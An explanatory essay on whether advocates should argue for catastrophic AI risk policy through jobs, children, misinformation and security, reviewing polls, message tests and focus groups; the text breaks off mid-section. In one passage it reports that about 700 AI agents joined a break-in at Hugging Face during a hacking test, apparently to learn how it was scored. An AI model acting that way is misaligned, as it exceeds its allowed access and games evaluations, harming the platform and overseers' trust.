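# Arguing for catastrophic AI risk policy through jobs, children, misinformation and national security

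## What does it mean to reframe AI catastrophe around familiar concerns?

Reframing AI catastrophe means arguing for protections against the worst outcomes of advanced AI by pointing to harms the public already worries about, such as lost jobs, harm to children, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and threats to national security. Advocates who do this fear mass death or a loss of human control, but doubt that saying so directly will win them the laws they want. Some people who share these fears want them stated outright instead, some AI ethics scholars object to both approaches, and other critics think the fears are overblown.

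Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, by accident or through misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A nearer harm is one that is already occurring or that people widely expect soon. It can be of any size, so unemployment on a huge scale would count.

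A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes as the reason to care or act. Every message has one, including a message that opens with extinction. An advocate can change the frame without changing the facts or the policy. For example, an advocate can argue for the same law requiring safety tests on AI models by warning that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or that it might coach a teenager through self-harm.

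The case for switching frames depends on a distinction between concern and salience. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about AI, and salience is how highly they rank it among the issues they care about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that salience is what matters for legislation. When the public ranks an issue low, they write, elites and institutions settle the policy, which in the United States favours an industry with money for lobbying and elections. They write as strategists as well as scholars, since three of the four work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues.

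### The gap between worry and priority

Most Americans say AI worries them, almost regardless of how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of random samples of US adults and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the wording changed the margin. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. At the two ends of an Ipsos scale, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

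Similar majorities express concern about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out at the end of September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk is real. That is a generous reading, since a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely, and the question asked only whether AI "could potentially" pose the threat. It is harder to discount the 86% who supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about autonomous agents doing it.

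The October poll from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, had similar results. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about as many wanted the government to protect workers. This suggests that people care about loss of control about as much as they care about jobs. If concern were all that mattered, advocates would have little reason to reframe catastrophic risk around jobs.

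But AI ranks low when people weigh it against other problems. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the economy and the cost of living with 11% each. "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, rounded to zero. Its highest monthly share that year had been 1%, in April.

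The July results predate the autumn's news about AI agents, but later surveys do not suggest that voters' top priorities have changed much. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

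The most detailed evidence from outside the United States comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public engagement with AI risk. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so they ranked it low because other problems worried them more, not because they were content with it.

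GZERO Media (2026) described one conflicting result, a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The poll covered rich and emerging economies from Canada to Vietnam. The method may account for some of the difference, because respondents who see AI on a list will pick it more often than respondents who have to think of it themselves. The countries and dates also differ. The safest conclusion is that AI ranks low in the United States and, at least as of 2025, in the European countries Seismic surveyed, but that this may be changing.

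The nearer harms also barely register in Gallup's table, which is a problem for reframing. In July, 1% of respondents named unemployment and jobs, 1% named national security, and children's needs rounded to zero. An advocate who switches from extinction to jobs is therefore still raising an issue that few respondents named. Broad discontent with the economy and the government tops the list, and the advocate has to use the nearer harm to connect AI to that discontent.

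Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable, especially people with less money and less trust in institutions. Polls about work show both the promise and the limits of this idea. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. But Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, though that was up seven points in a year.

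People do not always keep these worries apart. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who worried mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks, but who also brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. One interview proves nothing about the public at large, but reframers hope to work with this sort of mixture.

### Did fear of losing control collapse?

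Two incompatible claims about concern over loss of control both trace back to Seismic. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60%, while advocates in 2026 were repeating a claim that it had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If concern had fallen that far, it would be a strong argument that years of talk about catastrophe had backfired.

Neither figure comes from asking the same question twice. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the 60% to "various polls", of which Seismic's is only one. Seismic did all its fieldwork in June 2025, so the 67% used to show the fall presumably comes from an earlier poll. People repeat the claim of a fall without giving the wording of either question.

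Wording alone could produce a drop of that size. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* pools published surveys, groups their questions by theme and averages the answers. Across 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control, about 62% of respondents expressed concern. Across 13 questions on extinction or catastrophe the figure was 49%, and across five questions on whether people perceive an extinction risk it was 28%. The question groups cover different countries, so the comparison is rough. Still, a pollster who asked about concern one year and perceived risk two years later could find that the figure had halved even if nobody had changed their mind.

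Surveys that track opinion over time show no collapse in concern about AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then measured 51%, 50% and, in 2026, 52% again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose among American liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Neither series would show a fall confined to Europe, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite some polls in which concern about AI harms declined. But the evidence fits steady concern much better than a halving, and the drop from 67% to 36% can't be treated as a trend without results from the same question in both years.

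### From extinction statements to wider messages

Direct warnings about AI catastrophe were most prominent in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In November governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Even then the messages were mixed, and the pause letter raised propaganda and automated jobs as well as loss of control. By July 2025 the emphasis was shifting. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented AI as a threat to relationships and other personal matters,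 and identified five groups of people close to taking civic action. That November Trippenbach and colleagues explicitly advised leading with jobs and children, citing a message test in which extinction came last. In 2026 some advocates also turned to residents already fighting data centres over water and electricity bills. Others continued to warn bluntly of catastrophe, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2026 Ortutay and Sanders described AI evading human control as an increasingly pressing concern.

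Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the 2023 statements had not produced a mass movement. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic. And they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

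These findings are about people in general, and the authors apply them to AI by analogy. Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample, because *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion by depicting mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew the images of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. This is reasonable, but if familiarity is what counts, then each publicised incident of an AI agent getting around its restrictions makes catastrophe easier to imagine and weakens their case for talking about other concerns instead.

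### Four ways to link a nearer harm to catastrophe

"Talking about something else" can describe very different conduct. Suppose a group called Test It First wants a law barring companies from releasing a frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested its safety. The founders mainly fear loss of control, but they decide to address parents, and their leaflet opens with the story of a chatbot that encouraged a lonely 14-year-old to hide thoughts of suicide from her family. Her story might relate to the founders' fear in any of four ways.

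One is a shared cause, meaning that both harms arise from the same feature of AI. The group might tell parents that the company never intended the chatbot to behave like that. Its engineers trained the model on vast amounts of text and on human ratings, could not predict everything it would do, and learned of the problem from the girl's parents. A far more capable model built the same way could also behave in ways its makers neither intended nor noticed, with much worse results. This claim could be factually wrong. If the company had knowingly tuned the chatbot to keep teenagers talking, the cause would be a commercial decision, and the story would be poor evidence about loss of control. If the cause is shared, the group would also have to count success in making chatbots reliably safe for children as some reassurance about catastrophe.

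A shared remedy is a less demanding connection, because the two harms may have nothing in common except that one policy would reduce both. Under the group's bill, the laboratory would check how a model responds to a suicidal teenager, and whether it gives useful help with making a pathogen or resists being switched off. A terrorist's use of AI has little to do with the design of a companion chatbot, but the parents don't need a theory that connects them, only a bill that includes the tests that protect their children. Whether the bill does that depends on how it is drafted. If the law covered only the very largest models, and the girl's chatbot ran on a small one, the leaflet would be offering parents a remedy that would not address their problem.

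The chatbot story can also serve as an entry point that gets parents to listen before the group openly raises its larger fear. At a school meeting, for example, a speaker might spend half an hour on chatbots and then say, "I should tell you why we started this group. We think that future systems could escape human control, and the same law would require tests for that." Parents who hear this before signing the petition can still decide to leave. If they first read it in a newsletter six months later, they have already lent their names.

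The story can also be a pretext. Suppose the leaflet and the bill are the same, word for word, but the founders have told their speakers never to mention loss of control, and they privately expect to drop the child-safety tests in return for votes on the rest. Parents are then working for a law whose real purpose the organisers are hiding from them. If the founders make that trade, the campaign becomes a bait-and-switch, because the group has won support on one ground and used it for something its supporters did not knowingly back.

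Readers of the leaflet could not tell the pretext from the honest campaign, because the difference lies in what the founders intend and disclose. Whether the harms share a cause or a remedy is a separate question that depends on how AI works and what the bill contains. A group might draft a law that would protect children and still hide its reasons for wanting it, and a candid group might be wrong about the shared cause. How much candour each kind of link requires is a moral question, but leading with the 14-year-old does not by itself make the campaign a pretext, since the founders had to lead with something.

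## Which messages about AI move people to act?

Advocates can look for their strongest opening by running a message test, a survey or experiment that compares how well different wordings or themes persuade people or move them to act. Two tests bear directly on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues ran one in the United States in October 2025, and Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies protest movements, published the other in March 2026. Extinction came last in both. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one.

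### Picking the best and the worst

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 Americans which would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The study used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give high marks to everything, so this method makes them choose between messages. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and marked the most and least compelling. This made 60 showings per person and 63,780 in total, or about 3,540 for each message.

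The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, if a message about layoffs appeared 3,540 times, and people picked it as best 1,239 times and as worst 531 times, its score would be (1,239 − 531) / 3,540 = 0.20. Scores range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time it appeared, to 1, for one picked as best every time. If people chose at random, every message would score about zero.

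Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average roughly zero. Some theme would finish first and another last whether all 18 messages made people want to act or none did. A middling score is also ambiguous, because a message that a third of viewers love and a third hate gets the same zero as one that nobody notices.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored very well, and their scores varied least, so it hardly mattered which of the three messages people saw. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract ranks it last "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, since it came fourth of six among people aged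 18 to 24.

In a test like this, one message can lower the result for a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme, while the other two averaged zero. Similarly, the test strictly shows only that three particular sentences about existential risk did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the writing, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased. That is decent evidence about jobs and children but weaker evidence about extinction, because the researchers ran the test to validate a case they had already made against extinction messaging, and a writer who believed in such messages might have produced better ones.

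Messages about weapons did better than messages about inequality or mental health, even though they concerned mass death through misuse, a catastrophic AI risk. Nearer harms therefore don't always make more effective messages than catastrophe. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security had raised the scores that month, and they may be right. Still, respondents seem to have been less receptive to messages about extinction in particular, not to every message about mass death.

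### The British trial

Social Change Lab's trial, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, involved 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) describes a test of 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction.

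Social Change Lab had proposed a split-sample design, in which different groups read different arguments, in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier funding appeal on Manifund. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike at the start, and later differences in willingness to act can be attributed to the arguments. If the 11 groups were about equal in size, roughly 300 people read each argument.

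On the trial's index of willingness to act, the environment scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest theme at 100 and scaled the others against it. The scores are not percentages of people, and if they were scaled this way, they show only the arguments' relative strength. If the environmental argument made an extra 10% of readers willing to join a campaign, extinction would have added 1.4%, a gap that should matter to a campaigner. But if the environmental argument added only 2%, the gap would be under two percentage points, which chance could easily produce in groups of 300.

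People often say they will act and then don't, so the researchers also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed it. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes little effort at the end of a survey. The figure combines the readers of every argument, so we can't tell whether people who read about water and energy signed more often than people who read about extinction. It also doesn't show how many would have signed without reading any argument.

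Rogers and colleagues also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. They randomised the arguments but not the emotions, so the association may only reflect that people already inclined to protest get angry more easily. But the association makes sense if people act when they can see someone to blame.

Rogers and Eubanks have a stake in the result. Rogers is a research director at Social Change Lab. Eubanks runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given money to Social Change Lab and has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Their article uses the trial to urge climate funders to support such groups too. These ties don't make the result wrong, but it would be good for a group with no stake in climate campaigning to repeat the trial.

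### Why did jobs do worse in Britain?

The two tests disagree less than they appear to. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so jobs could not have ranked below it. The themes that roughly match rank in the same order in both countries, with jobs above relationships or children, and extinction last. The match is imperfect because an argument about AI companions replacing friends differs from one about a child in danger, which might have scored much higher. An American test that included water and electricity bills might well have had a different winner. Rogers and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

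The outcome measured probably matters too. The American respondents compared messages and judged which ones would make them act, while the British participants read an argument and then reported how willing they were to act. Someone could easily consider jobs the most compelling reason to act without planning to do anything. Rogers and colleagues note that job displacement is the AI harm people mention most without prompting, even though it was much less effective at moving people to act.

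Trippenbach and colleagues found the same problem in their focus groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts some doubt on jobs ranking first, because a person who sees retraining as the answer has little reason to write to a representative. A data centre, by contrast, needs planning permission, and residents know who grants it.

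The ranking changes again when people are asked what concerns them. Social Change Lab's research found that AI-enabled warfare worried people most, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). But the environment came first when the researchers measured willingness to act, so the finding about worry doesn't support the network's conclusion that warfare was the issue most likely to set off protests.

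Climate researchers have found that different interventions can work best for different kinds of action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Stressing the issue's social relevance did most to get people to share articles and petitions. Getting them to think about the future did most to motivate a broad range of other actions, such as donating, volunteering and driving less. If the same is true of AI, a group that wants signatures and a group that wants volunteers may need different messages.

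The extinction message came last in both the American and British tests, so its poor result is hard to attribute to the American test's forced ranking. Ranking could still have hurt the message, because a warning about the end of humanity may seem more far-fetched beside layoffs and a child's suicide than on its own. The British test showed people one message at a time, which is closer to how most campaign audiences hear them.

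The studies also differed in country and timing. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living in the United States helped jobs rank first. In Britain, Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexualised deepfakes, was getting the most attention. Rankings of messages therefore partly reflect the news at the time. Separating the effect of country from the effects of date and method would require a study that used the same messages and methods in both countries at the same time.

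### Is it the thought of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, understand exponential growth poorly and lack personal reference points. They call their use of these theories "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI. Their results still allow a rough check, because each explanation implies that some other messages should fail too.

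Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after talking with chatbots, and Trippenbach and colleagues use these cases to explain why the children theme did so well. This seems to conflict with the theory that people shut out reminders of death, which implies that messages about other deaths should do poorly. Defenders of the theory could reply that it concerns a person's own death, not another family's tragedy. That reply works less well for weapons of mass destruction, which could kill the person reading the message.

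People's difficulty grasping exponential growth more plausibly explains why they dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway progress, than why messages about jobs outperform messages about extinction. Forecasts that AI will soon replace most office workers also assume very rapid progress, yet the jobs message ranked first. Perhaps people find mass unemployment believable because they have seen factories close, regardless of how well they understand exponential growth.

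Personal reference fares best of the three, since work and family are among the most personal political issues. Even so, the messages about children were the second favourite of people who weren't parents. Respondents aged 65 and over were the keenest on the messages about both jobs and children, although many people of that age have retired. Other evidence also suggests that people look beyond themselves. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, 36% of people expressed low concern about AI's effects on their own lives, compared with 21% for its effects on society.

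A better explanation may be that people respond to harms they can easily picture, whoever suffers them. They can picture layoffs, a grieving family or a noisy data center at the edge of town. Human extinction is usually harder to picture, but that could be because advocates describe it poorly.

### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment on 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. It directly tested whether the way a risk is described affects people's concern. The researchers wrote two versions of short stories about several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. One version followed an individual victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Participants read one story and reported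 their concern about AI risks before and after.

All the stories raised concern, and the ones about a single victim raised it more. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect and had already found it in charitable giving and other kinds of helping. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the extra concern. The vividness explanation is less certain than the main result. Participants rated vividness themselves, so another quality of the stories, such as how sad they were, could have been responsible.

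The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports. So a harm that had never happened, of the kind associated with catastrophic misuse of AI, was more compelling than documented harms when it was told through one person's story. Harm to one person is far smaller than extinction, and the researchers measured concern rather than action. But the result raises the possibility that advocates have been comparing nearer harms that were described well with catastrophes that were described badly.

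Trippenbach and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stories. In their test, messages that stated a concrete risk did better than what they call emotionally vivid but detached storytelling. Length may explain the conflict. Ward's participants had a whole story in which to get to know the victim, whereas the line about the AI therapist was one sentence from an unnamed speaker. Ward's finding may therefore be much more useful to a campaign that makes films or gives talks than to one that has to fit its case on a placard.

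Vividness also doesn't show that a message is true. The researchers warn that it can go too far, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so in its portrayal of nuclear power. An advocate who told a story about human extinction through a sympathetic main character would have to invent every detail, and should give the audience some idea of how likely the story is.

### Hearing the argument in full

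Some evidence suggests that people do find the extinction argument persuasive when someone makes it to them directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

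Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

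The newcomers' answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reflexively dismiss talk of their own death. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the typical attendee arrived thinking the odds of catastrophe were about even. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, including anyone who left early in irritation. The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought was expected, though anonymity should have reduced the pressure to do so.

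Much shorter exposure may also raise concern. In the pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes with educational material on AI's catastrophic risks, and 79% reported that their concern had increased. The report presents this as proof that outreach is tractable. But people are not very good at judging how much a text has changed their mind, and an increase in concern is unsurprising after three minutes of alarming material.

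These findings don't contradict the message tests, because they measure something else. At Harvard, agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but no one recorded whether any of those people then acted on it. It is quite possible that a good explanation of extinction risk changes what people believe, while a single sentence about it doesn't get them to act. People can also accept the long-term danger and still care more about the present one, which is the usual pattern in a University of Zurich study that Neuroscience News reported.

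The clearest case of direct warnings leading to action comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction. A team of three from the group approached British parliamentarians, and more than a hundred from different parties publicly backed AI safety measures. We can't know how many would have done so if the team had talked about child safety instead. Parliamentarians are also used to long briefings on unlikely disasters, and publicly supporting causes is part of their job, so the same approach may not persuade members of the public to sign a petition.

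Longer conversations with ordinary people suggest that control matters to them, though perhaps in a different sense. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups with "Tech-Positive Urbanites", a segment of the public who are well educated, politically active and worried about their own jobs. These participants saw AI's role in the economy as part of a wider loss of control, but the remarks the paper quotes are about the exploitation of cheap labour and about rich people who "just see dollar signs". They feared losing control to other people, so an advocate would be wrong to take their concern as worry about AI systems that no one can switch off.

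### The few who do most of the work

Both message tests report averages, which can hide a strong effect on a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger are what moved the AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They suggest that its members are unusual in being able to engage with such messages. That is probably right, but a movement needs unusual people. A message that made one person in 100 a full-time organiser and had no effect on the other 99 would do terribly in best-worst scaling. A young campaign might still prefer it to a message that gets 25 people to sign something and forget about it.

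By numbers alone, recent events favour local concerns. In February 2026, Pause AI and Pull the Plug, two groups that campaign against the current course of AI, led hundreds of people on a march in London that the Contentious Politics of AI Network called the biggest anti-AI protest ever. In Seattle, according to Rogers and colleagues, residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. The gap is very large even allowing for two differences. Sending an email is much easier than marching, and Seattle residents had a council vote to influence, while the marchers were outside the offices of Google DeepMind, which doesn't have to listen to them.

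Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, describes a British public that already has strong and largely protective views on AI. Advocates in Britain, at least, may therefore not need to change many opinions. Getting people to act on their views is harder, and it matters a great deal which cause they act for.

### Action for what?

The emails in Seattle were about data centres. A person who objects to how much water a data centre uses can get everything they want without any change in how companies build or test AI. Rogers and colleagues describe how campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning there, and learned that the project's cooling system would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually agreed to make the project smaller and to stop using water for cooling, and then it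 went ahead. The campaigners won a real concession on water, but anyone who had joined them out of fear of losing control of AI gained very little.

Neither message test can show which policy people would support after a message moved them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked about petitions and contacting representatives in general, without tying these to a bill. Social Change Lab's petition called for "AI regulation", which people could take to mean limits on water use, help for laid-off workers or safety tests for frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns on nearer harms might get no further than age restrictions or parental controls, which could satisfy the public without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

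Test It First, the imaginary group with the leaflet for parents, would need a different experiment. It could show each set of people a different message, then show them all its bill on independent testing and ask whether they supported it. It could then ask whether they would accept parental controls instead. The message that brought in the most signatures might also attract the supporters most willing to accept that substitute.

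## Does concern about a nearer harm carry over to catastrophe?

People who join a campaign because of jobs or children are less likely to settle for parental controls if they also come to fear a catastrophe. That requires carry-over, meaning that hearing about a nearer harm makes people more concerned about catastrophic risk. Without carry-over, reframing can reduce catastrophic risk only if the policy the campaign wins covers both harms.

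Some advocates expect concern about nearer harms to carry over naturally. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder new to AI safety bets that "an engaged public is a teachable one". A parent who starts by worrying about AI companions might learn why nobody can make them reliably safe for children, and then see what that implies for more powerful systems. This is plausible, but no published randomised study seems to have tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from focus groups.

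### From jobs to rogue agents

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, in late July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages appeal to them or put them off.

Engagious, which researches political messages, expected to have to start with the worries people already had and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. The script it recommended begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then moves to recent misbehaviour by AI agents, then to future dangers (people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself), and finally to regulation.

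In the first round, Engagious failed to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. It argued that listeners should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had themselves issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing. If Engagious kept to its planned order, the conservatives had already heard about present-day harms, and any concern they felt about those harms did not make catastrophe seem plausible to them. This counts against the idea that concern about nearer harms carries over to catastrophe.

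The full extent of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public before the second round. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Engagious replaced the company chiefs' warnings with an account of this incident and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

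The second round suggests that people take loss of control more seriously when they hear of a case that resembles it. The break-in did real harm, but unlike a layoff or a dangerous chatbot, it involved agents acting outside their makers' control, which makes it a small example of what advocates fear. This success doesn't show that concern about jobs carried over to loss of control. The account of the break-in might have worked just as well if it had come first.

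The incident is also limited as evidence, because agents trying to beat a test are very different from agents that threaten humanity. A listener who isn't told about the motive may imagine something more sinister. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. That is a fair reason to worry about more capable agents, and an advocate can give it while also explaining the motive.

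The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had warned that such films could make an AI takeover seem like something out of a superhero story. In these groups the films may have helped, because people could connect them to a real event.

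### How much can focus groups show?

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The rounds took place weeks apart, and the news about AI changed in between. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The claim that AI is making people dumber had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, and Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive before they heard about the future dangers.

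Small numbers make this worse. Engagious doesn't give the size of its groups, but suppose each had ten people. If three conservative men accepted the argument in July and six in August, the difference could easily come from who turned up. People in a focus group also hear one another, so one horrified participant can affect the rest. Focus groups are good for finding where people stop accepting an argument, and Engagious used them well for that. To measure how much the Hugging Face account helped, Engagious would need to randomly assign a few hundred people to hear one version or the other during the same week.

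### Support without fear

Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding may matter more to advocates. The summary lists the policies as government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Several of these would be high priorities for someone who feared loss of control.

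National polling also supports this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards, while 73% expressed concern about human survival. Even if the 14% who did not support the standards were all among the 27% who did not express concern, the rest of that 27%, or 13% of the sample, supported the standards. So at least 13 in every 27 respondents who did not express concern, or nearly half, were supporters.

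Advocates may not need concern about nearer harms to carry over to catastrophe if people will support the right policy without fearing catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues don't rely on carry-over, and plan instead to use everyday concerns to create "policy demand", public pressure for measures that would also reduce the larger risks. In an online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use made people more favourable to regulation, which offers some support for the first part of this plan, that everyday concerns can create demand for policy.

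But people in a focus group can agree to a policy without giving anything up. Fear of catastrophe would matter more if legislators offered to keep local control over data centres but drop the kill switch, because somebody would then have to care enough about the kill switch to object. It would also matter for demands that require more sacrifice, such as a halt to developing more powerful models. Few people would accept the economic cost of a halt unless they thought something very bad might happen without one.

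The groups showed some of these limits. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

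### Evidence from the opposite direction

Much larger experiments have examined how the two kinds of concern interact, but mainly in the direction less useful to reframers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people take present harms less seriously. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

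Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. All participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

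The table shows how reading about existential risks changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

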